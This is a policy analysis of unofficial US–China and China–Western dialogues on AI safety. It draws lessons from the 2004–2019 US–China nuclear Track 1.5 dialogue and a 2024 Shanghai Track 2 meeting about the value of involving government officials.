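A week before the September summit, *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) described an informal network of dialogues at think tanks and universities. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that hosts safety forums, has tried to count them. In spring 2024, its database listed eight China–Western Track 1.5 and Track 2 dialogues on AI held since 2022. Only two focused on frontier AI safety and governance.

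In September 2026, Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, wrote in the newsletter ChinaTalk that Concordia counted 12 "Track IIs" between China and the West. The same month, Thorbecke (2026) put the number at "a dozen" in a Bloomberg column, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, but included Track 1.5 dialogues. Both may have relied on the annual report that Concordia AI announced in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, on 14 July 2026.

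| Source and date | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI, spring 2024 | US–China Track 1.5 and Track 2 dialogues on any subject | At least 40 |
| Concordia AI, spring 2024 | China–Western dialogues focused on AI, since 2022 | 8 |
| Concordia AI, spring 2024 | Those of the 8 that focused on frontier AI safety | 2 |
| Kimmel, September 2026 | China–Western Track 2 dialogues on AI, citing Concordia AI | 12 |
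| Thorbecke, September 2026 | China–Western Track 1.5 and Track 2 discussions, since 2023 | About 12 |

Estimates of the field's growth since 2024 depend on what Kimmel's count of 12 dialogues covers. The number has risen by half if the count covers AI in general, and sixfold if it covers only frontier safety. Kimmel gives the figure in a passage about AI safety but does not define its scope. Neither author separates Track 1.5 from Track 2, so the totals do not show how often officials attend.

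It is also hard to decide what counts as an AI dialogue. Three meetings from 2025 show the range:

- The Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs held the third round of an AI Track 2 dialogue by video in February. As Tencent News' *The Third Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue Held Successfully* (2025) reports, its delegation included a former ambassador to Washington and a former deputy secretary-general of the State Council.
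- In April, Tsinghua's CISS and the Carnegie Endowment held an online dialogue on US–China cooperation and competition in AI and on the spread of AI in developing countries, according to CISS (2025).
- In December, the Chinese Grandview Institute and the British mediation organisation Inter Mediate held a dialogue on strategic security in Beijing. Its subjects included the effect of AI on nuclear security, according to CUSEF (2025), a foundation that supported the meeting.

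The first two are clearly about AI, but not clearly about frontier safety. The third might belong in a count of nuclear dialogues instead. New dialogues have also widened the range of subjects. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), the first China–Western discussions of how AI affects biological security took place in a forum that the Nuclear Threat Initiative launched in April 2024 and in a dialogue series run by the organisation INHR.

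### Why American officials are hard to invite

American officials have attended Track 1.5 talks with China. USIP describes a delegation that visited Beijing for the fifth round of a dialogue on avoiding crises. The delegation included a former chief of naval operations as well as officials from the Pentagon and State Department.

Such a delegation became harder to assemble in July 2025, when the Pentagon suspended its staff's participation in think-tank and research events until further notice. Days earlier, it had withdrawn its speakers from the Aspen Security Forum, a large annual conference. Its stated concern was lending its name to organisations whose values the administration rejected, not contact with China. But a convenor would presumably have needed an exception to bring a serving Pentagon official to a US–China dialogue run by a think tank, since that is also a think-tank event.

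It is unclear how much of the suspension remains in force. On 26 and 27 August 2026, the Singapore research school RSIS held a meeting for Singaporeans, Americans and Chinese. The more than 40 guests included senior defence officials, according to *RSIS 7th Trilateral Exchange 2026 Examines the Next Phase of US-China Relations* (2026), published by Singapore's defence ministry (MINDEF). If some of those officials were American, the Pentagon had eased the suspension or made an exception, but they could equally all have been Singaporean or Chinese.

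The suspension matters more for talks on military AI than for a scientists' meeting on loss of control, because much of the expertise on loss of control lies outside the Pentagon. A convenor who looks elsewhere must decide whom to invite. Asia Society lists the Commerce, Energy, State and Treasury departments, the National Security Agency and the White House science office among the bodies with something to contribute on frontier AI. None of them clearly controls model evaluation, release decisions or talks with China about AI risks. A single official could describe one agency's view but might not know the others', and inviting officials from all of them would change the character of a scientists' meeting.

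Secrecy narrows the choice further. An executive order of June 2026 began setting up a classified process for evaluating the cyber capabilities of AI models. Officials who know the results may be unable to discuss them with Chinese scientists, even if they attend in a private capacity.

### Suspicion of contact with China

Some American policymakers object to the dialogues regardless of who attends. Guest and Williams examine two fears. One is that participants will help a rival build more capable AI. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, makes the model both easier to control and more useful. Explaining a safety method can therefore improve the other side's products.

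The other fear is that participants will reveal how advanced their country's systems are when their government wants to keep this secret. They might do so deliberately, to build trust, or accidentally, while discussing companies' investments. Guest and Williams suggest safer subjects, such as red lines, risk assessments and ways to test models. They also point out that AI companies may worry about what their employees disclose. This concern applies to a meeting like Geneva, where the Western participants worked for developers and could have known about unreleased models.

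An official may make either problem worse or better. Someone with access to classified information has more to reveal, but probably has more training in what not to say. An official may also recognise a subject as sensitive when a scientist would see it as ordinary research.

A third complaint is that the United States has to make concessions just to get China to talk. According to Kimmel, some American critics think China benefits from long discussions that change nothing, or wants to look responsible without accepting limits. Thorbecke reports suspicion in China too, where a social media account affiliated with CCTV warned that AI safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise. Officials in either country may therefore hesitate to be seen at a meeting, even if no rule forbids it.

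Non-officials, by contrast, can be accused of conducting diplomacy without authority. The legal risk is small, since American prosecutors have charged only two people under the Logan Act of 1799, both in the nineteenth century, and convicted neither. The political risk is greater, because an accusation can damage a scientist's reputation or funding even without a prosecution. Briefing the government first, as the Geneva organisers reportedly did, reduces the political risk but does not remove it.

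### Do convenors leave officials out, or can they not get them?

If no officials attend a dialogue, the convenor may have preferred Track 2 or may have failed to persuade any official to come. Only the invitations and refusals would show which, and convenors seldom publish either.

Several convenors seem to have kept officials out by choice, at least from part of their meetings. The IDAIS organisers arranged for Chinese officials to meet the scientists, so they could presumably have asked some to join the discussions. The Shaikh Group was in touch with three governments, but no account of the Geneva talks mentions an official from any of them attending. This may have been the convenor's preference or the governments'.

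Some researchers also want to assign different subjects to different tracks. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* recommends that governments discuss national security matters, including tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to keep models from non-state actors, while Track 2 dialogues explore new approaches to safety. Track 2 dialogues would then have less need for officials. But in practice the two agendas overlap, because the IDAIS scientists have made their most detailed proposals on many of the subjects the paper assigns to governments.

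Unavailability probably explains the absence of American officials since mid-2025 better than convenors' choice does. The Asia Society co-hosted a dialogue whose format allows for officials, but no American official appears in the reports. The Pentagon's suspension, the division of responsibility among agencies and the political risk of meeting Chinese counterparts would have made recruitment harder. Staff of the British AI safety institute, by contrast, contributed to the Singapore Consensus in 2025, so a convenor who leaves out British technical officials is more likely to be making a choice.

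Kimmel's research suggests that a dialogue without people who have negotiated for a government may lack their caution about which topics officials could discuss productively. Kimmel asked seven former American officials with experience of US–China talks, and six people involved in Track 2 or AI safety work, to rate twelve possible topics for an official dialogue. Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable. But the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to repair weaknesses in open-source software. The other group was more optimistic about almost every topic.

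The sample is very small and came largely from Kimmel's own contacts. The former officials may also be too pessimistic, because they spent years in talks that failed for reasons unrelated to AI. Still, they know how such talks break down. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended several official dialogues, including climate talks. During the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon, the Chinese military did not connect a call from the American defence secretary on a line meant for crises. A scientist drafting a proposal for an AI hotline would benefit from hearing about these failures, and a former official could explain them as well as a serving one.

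Three of the four topics that rank highest on feasibility and value combined concern weapons of mass destruction, biosecurity and non-state actors. The IDAIS scientists had chosen similar subjects in London five months earlier, so they had arrived, with no officials reported present, at an agenda that experienced negotiators might find workable.

Kimmel says governments should move "closer to the margins" of Track 2 dialogues, explain which gaps in their knowledge need filling, and invite written comments from AI companies, academics and safety organisations before official talks begin. Kimmel does not ask for officials to join the scientists' discussions.

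## The US–China nuclear dialogue: fifteen years with officials, then without

Some governments have been far more involved in unofficial dialogues than Kimmel proposes. The US government paid for a nuclear dialogue with China that brought serving officials and officers together from 2004 to 2019, then withdrew its support. In March 2024, one of the former organisers held a similar meeting in Shanghai without serving officials. Comparing that meeting with the earlier ones gives a rough test of what officials add.

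### Who paid and who came

Santoro and Gromoll (2020) reviewed the Track 1.5 years in *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China*, written for the Pacific Forum, the Honolulu institute that ran most of the meetings. Both had taken part, Santoro as a co-organiser and Gromoll while working on nonproliferation at the State Department. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA) paid for almost all of the dialogue and also sponsored the review. The review is therefore an insiders' account, though Santoro and Gromoll are open about the failures.

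The Pacific Forum worked with the US Naval Postgraduate School and two Chinese partners: the China Foundation for International and Strategic Studies, which is affiliated with the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, which is affiliated with the Foreign Ministry. In *Taking Stock*, a collection of papers by American and Chinese participants, Roberts (2020) counts 22 meetings, half in Beijing and half in Hawaii. DTRA spent about $5 million over the fifteen years, or roughly $230,000 per meeting.

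In one of the papers, Yao Yunzhu, a retired PLA major general, writes that the first Beijing meeting had 29 participants and later ones had more than 80. She says the Chinese team came to include serving and retired officers, diplomats, commerce ministry officials and nuclear weapons scientists. The Americans included senior officials from the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, as well as retired commanders of the US nuclear and Pacific forces.

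The Second Artillery (now called the Rocket Force), the PLA branch that operates China's nuclear missiles, joined the dialogue gradually. It sent nobody to the first meetings. From about 2009 its representatives sat against the back wall and rarely spoke. Later they moved to the table and presented papers.

Everyone attended in a private capacity, and the organisers began each meeting by reminding participants of this and asking them not to quote one another by name. But State and Defense Department officials advised the organisers beforehand on timing, content and the messages Washington wanted to convey, and heard about the discussions afterwards. The American government therefore also had a say in the agenda, although the usual worry about Track 1.5 is vetting by the Chinese state.

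Participants did not agree on what to call the meetings. Santoro and Gromoll classify the whole series as Track 1.5, while Yao Yunzhu says the Beijing meetings gained that status only in 2009. *U.S.-China Strategic Dialogue Phase V* (Glosny and Twomey, 2010) calls a Hawaii meeting "track II" even though officials attended.

### How frank the discussions were

In the early years, Chinese participants arrived with prepared talking points, especially on Taiwan. Santoro and Gromoll estimate that it took three to five years to build enough trust for the Chinese participants to say which policies were under review or in dispute in Beijing. From the late 2000s, they sometimes disagreed with one another in front of the Americans. In 2008, the Americans learned of a high-level review of China's no-first-use policy, its promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

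The Chinese participants became more open in the same years that more officials and officers joined, which counts against the claim that officials make a discussion less candid. Familiarity alone could explain the change, since many of the same people met about twice a year. Still, the presence of officials did not stop participants from speaking frankly once they knew one another.

Serving officers could be blunt too. PLA participants replied "We are not idiots" when Americans insisted that their missile defences in East Asia were aimed only at North Korea.

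The Chinese side would not reveal the size of its nuclear arsenal or its future plans, and at first it refused to put crisis management on the agenda. Small groups and simulated crises involving fictional countries made conversation easier. In an exercise on the collapse of North Korea, the Chinese players avoided saying what China would do. They later explained that there would be trouble if North Korea learned that China was discussing the subject with Americans, a concern that would have applied to professors as well as generals.

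### What the dialogue achieved

Much of the early work was on vocabulary. To Chinese participants, "deterrence" suggested blackmail, so they were alarmed when Americans spoke of strengthening it. The Americans used "strategic stability" to mean a situation in which neither country has a reason to use nuclear weapons in a crisis or to start an arms race, while the Chinese applied the term to the whole US–China relationship. Reaching a common understanding of these basic concepts took four to five years, and the two sides never fully agreed on a definition of strategic stability.

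The dialogue also exposed a dangerous misconception among some Chinese participants, who reasoned that destroying American satellites early in a conflict would calm it, because US forces depend on satellites and would have to back down. The Americans answered that such an attack would escalate the conflict and might warrant a nuclear response. The Chinese participants seemed incredulous, and both sides began to take the subject much more seriously. The warning was probably more convincing from people who had worked on American nuclear policy than it would have been from an academic.

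Yao Yunzhu found two technical presentations especially memorable. In one, an American explained how the United States and Russia verify each other's arms reductions. In the other, the Chinese nuclear scientist Hu Side described the modernisation of China's arsenal.

The dialogue produced no agreement between the governments. *Reaching an Inflection Point?* (Cossa, Glosserman and Santoro, 2016) reports that the organisers circulated a draft joint statement on "rules of the road" for nuclear weapons, space and cyberspace at the tenth Beijing meeting, in June 2016. Neither later review mentions a finished version. In *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues*, Santoro (2022) regretted that participants had mostly explained their countries' positions and seldom tried to solve problems.

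The dialogue also influenced policy less than its guest lists might suggest. Roberts, a Pentagon official responsible for nuclear policy from 2009 to 2013, credits it with helping new officials learn the subject quickly and letting the American side test ideas. But he concludes that American policy did not adapt to what participants learned. The Chinese Communist Party rejected its experts' apparently unanimous advice to accept an American invitation to official talks. Santoro considers it impossible to establish the dialogues' effect on either government.

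### Why American support ended

The Americans had wanted the dialogue to lead to official talks on nuclear weapons. Yao Yunzhu lists four reasons they gave for ending it:

- the Chinese organiser had not responded adequately to requests for another Beijing meeting since 2017;
- China's growing and secretive arsenal called for official talks;
- the unofficial dialogue had failed to bring such talks about;
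- China was sending less senior people.

Roberts adds that DTRA wanted to spend the money on dialogues with allies and partners. Support ended in 2019 or in March 2020, according to the reviews. The Americans had given China until March 2020 to reschedule the Beijing meeting.

China postponed the 2018 Beijing meeting, citing new American sanctions on a PLA department and its head. US visas became harder for Chinese participants to get, and several reported harassment at American airports. No Rocket Force officers attended the last Hawaii meeting, in 2019.

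Academics and researchers from both countries nevertheless agreed to continue as Track 2 and met in Beijing that autumn. Pugwash's *The Sino-US Nuclear Strategic Relationship and International Security* (2019) describes a separate meeting of scholars and former officials in Shanghai in December. As relations worsened, non-officials were therefore easier to keep in the talks than serving officers. Until 2018, however, the Track 1.5 dialogue had continued with little delay despite disputes over American arms sales to Taiwan.

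### Did the dialogue take the place of official talks?

The argument about candour compares Track 1.5 with Track 2, but the American complaint was about Track 1. The more useful it is for a government to question another country's officials at an unofficial meeting, the less reason it has to accept official talks, where it might have to reveal information or make commitments.

Chinese participants gave the Americans grounds for this complaint. After repeated American requests for official talks, the Chinese participants began to say that such talks were unnecessary because the Track 1.5 dialogue was regular and successful. *US-China Strategic Nuclear Relations* (Cossa, Glosserman and Santoro, 2015) reports that at the ninth Beijing meeting, in February 2015, some senior Chinese participants doubted that official talks could examine issues in the same depth and called the unofficial discussion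 "richer".

Washington tried to make the official channel more attractive. In 2010 it offered China a detailed briefing on its new nuclear strategy, but only in official talks. China declined, and Santoro and Gromoll have no doubt that it expected to get the information elsewhere.

The Americans later undermined their own approach by letting China receive a briefing without agreeing to official talks. China had turned down official briefings on THAAD, a missile-defence system that the United States planned to deploy in South Korea. At the request of the US National Security Council, the organisers added a THAAD presentation to the agenda of the 2016 Track 1.5 meeting. The Chinese participants asked detailed questions and left better informed, though unconvinced.

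The main reply to the objection is that China had other reasons to refuse official talks. It expected the Americans to press for details of its forces and believed it had more to lose as the weaker nuclear power. It had also been reluctant before the Track 1.5 dialogue existed, holding back after the two presidents agreed to a high-level nuclear dialogue in 1997. The two defence ministries held one official seminar on nuclear issues in April 2008, while the Track 1.5 dialogue was running. They postponed the next session because of an American arms sale to Taiwan, and official talks did not resume.

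Closing the unofficial channel did not quickly bring China into official talks either. Zhao (2024), in *Underlying Challenges and Near-Term Opportunities for Engaging China*, describes an official consultation on arms control in November 2023 as the first such effort in recent years. Torode, Doyle and Chen (2024), in *U.S. and China hold first informal nuclear talks in 5 years*, reported for Reuters that those talks had stalled by June 2024. The pandemic and worsening US–China relations make this an imperfect test, but China apparently did not need a Track 1.5 dialogue as an excuse to avoid official talks.

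The dialogue also won some Chinese supporters for official talks. After a friendly summit in 2013, many Chinese participants said they would recommend official talks to Beijing. One later complained that Beijing "was not listening to us". An article in China-US Focus likewise treats unofficial talks as a route to official ones, and recommends resuming Track 2 and Track 1.5 dialogues first.

At a workshop in 2020, Chinese experts argued that the Americans had let an unrealistic hope for official talks get in the way of a dialogue that was already useful to both countries. The criticism is fair, because the Americans had used the dialogue's survival as leverage, and when China did not give in, they lost a rare opportunity to talk to PLA officers. Santoro still insists that unofficial talks should work towards official ones and never substitute for them.

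### Shanghai, March 2024

The Pacific Forum, which Santoro now headed, organised the American side of the two-day Track 2 meeting in Shanghai. About half a dozen Americans attended, including former officials and scholars. The Chinese delegation consisted of scholars and analysts, several of them former PLA officers. Participants had held some broader discussions since the pandemic, but this was the only meeting to cover nuclear weapons in detail.

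The Americans asked whether China might use nuclear weapons, or threaten to, if it were losing a war over Taiwan. The Pentagon had said in October 2023 that China would consider this if defeat threatened Communist Party rule. The Chinese delegates replied that they were "absolutely convinced" China could win a war over Taiwan without nuclear weapons.

The Chinese delegates also said that China still followed its no-first-use policy and did not want as many nuclear weapons as the United States. In Santoro's summary, they held that nothing had changed and the Americans were exaggerating. The Pentagon estimated that China had 500 operational warheads and would probably have more than 1,000 by 2030, but the Chinese delegates did not discuss the details of the build-up.

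The State Department told Reuters it had known about the meeting but not taken part. A spokesperson said Track 2 talks could be "beneficial" but could not replace official negotiations, because many of these subjects are known only to small groups within the Chinese government. China's defence ministry and the Chinese delegates did not respond to Reuters.

Liu Chong, a Chinese participant from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, later wrote in his own account that earlier points of agreement were weakening, according to a translation published by Thomas in *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks*. His main example was "mutual vulnerability", the idea that each country could still retaliate after a nuclear attack by the other.

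Liu recalled that in earlier meetings, American scholars had said the United States could accept being vulnerable to China but would not announce it. In Shanghai, a well-known American scholar said the United States could accept retaliation with a few warheads but not with dozens or hundreds. Chinese scholars worried that this meant the United States might consider striking first. The two sides also disagreed about how AI and other new technologies affect strategic stability, though they generally agreed these technologies could make a crisis escalate faster.

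### Comparing the two formats

| | Track 1.5, 2004–2019 | Track 2, March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 22 meetings; more than 80 people at the largest | One meeting; about six Americans |
| Participants closest to government | Serving officials and officers | Former officials and former PLA officers |
| Taiwan and nuclear use | Some Chinese participants asked whether no-first-use covered Taiwan | Chinese delegates said China could win without nuclear weapons |
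| China's arsenal | No figures for its size, but some information about internal debates | No details of the build-up |
| Route into government | Officials heard the discussion; organisers briefed others | A confidential report to the US government; no known Chinese report |

The published accounts suggest that when officials were present, the Chinese participants were more willing to explore whether China's no-first-use pledge covers Taiwan. In the Track 1.5 years, some pointed out that Beijing considers Taiwan part of China, so a promise not to use nuclear weapons first against other countries might not apply there. In Shanghai, they reportedly gave a simple reassurance that was not new. Yao Yunzhu recalls that participants in the early dialogues already expected nuclear weapons to play little or no part in a conflict over Taiwan.

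The Track 2 meeting in Beijing in 2019 also counts against the idea that people speak independently once officials leave. Santoro and Gromoll describe the Chinese academics and analysts there as making "concerted and coordinated" comments about American military activity. Their government may have told them what to say, or they may have prepared the comments together because they shared concerns.

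Remarks were also harder to interpret without officials present. Liu treated the American scholar's definition of mutual vulnerability as a sign of a wider change, and no American official was there to confirm or correct that impression.

What was said in the dialogue clearly reached government more directly in the Track 1.5 years, at least on the American side. There is no evidence that either format changed either country's nuclear policy. The November 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons came eight months after the Shanghai meeting, but neither Reuters's nor Liu's account of the discussions mentions that subject.

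Several differences besides the absence of officials could explain these results. Relations were much worse in 2024, and China had greatly expanded its arsenal, which gave its participants more to be defensive about. Many of the participants had probably changed, although Santoro attended in both periods. The meetings had also resumed after a long gap, so it may be fairer to compare Shanghai with the stiff first meetings of the 2000s than with those of 2015 or 2016. The seniority and quality of the Chinese participants had already fallen sharply in 2018, while the dialogue was still Track 1.5.

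The Track 1.5 meetings are also better documented. The organisers published reports on many of them, while the only accounts of the Shanghai meeting are Liu's short article and the recollections of two American delegates, which agree with each other. More talks were planned for 2025, but a single meeting is too little to show what Track 2 could achieve over fifteen years.

### What AI scientists can learn from it

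Convenors of AI dialogues can copy the practice of inviting the same people repeatedly. If trust takes three to five years to develop, a participant who comes once will probably hear mostly prepared remarks. IDAIS already has a small core of regulars. But AI scientists cannot wait as long before discussing difficult subjects, because AI models can change completely in three years, whereas nuclear doctrine changes slowly. They may be able to move faster because they already share much of their technical vocabulary.

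The Second Artillery joined gradually, which suggests a way to include officials without letting them dominate. A convenor could first invite one or two technical officials to observe and later ask them to present a paper, which would be new for IDAIS. Scientists could judge from the early meetings whether the observers made their colleagues more cautious.

AI convenors should avoid relying on a single government for money. The regular meetings ended once DTRA lost patience, even though participants on both sides wanted to continue. A private donor can also withdraw, but is less likely to do so to pressure Beijing.

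The nuclear dialogue's lesson about who has the important information applies less easily to AI. Governments own nuclear weapons and keep the details secret, so PLA officers could explain things that no independent academic knew. Companies and laboratories build the most capable AI models, so in a discussion of how a model deceives its testers, the closest equivalent to a Rocket Force officer may be an engineer at a company like Zhipu AI or Anthropic. Officials are more useful on questions that only governments can answer, such as what evidence a regulator would accept before allowing a model's release.

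The nuclear case also provides little evidence on whether officials weaken a consensus statement. The organisers' reports gave the American authors' views and did not need Chinese approval. The 2016 draft on rules of the road came closest to a joint text, but the two sides did not finish it, and no account explains why.

The risk that an AI dialogue will replace official talks depends on its purpose. A statement by scientists asking governments to regulate developers cannot replace negotiations, because scientists cannot promise that any government will comply. A Track 1.5 meeting at which American and Chinese officials compared their safety tests could become a substitute, especially if the official AI talks that began in 2026 stalled. A convenor could reduce the risk by agreeing with both governments in advance which questions the meeting would prepare for the official talks. Threatening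 to cancel the meeting if those talks failed would be unwise, since that threat did not work on China in the nuclear dialogue.
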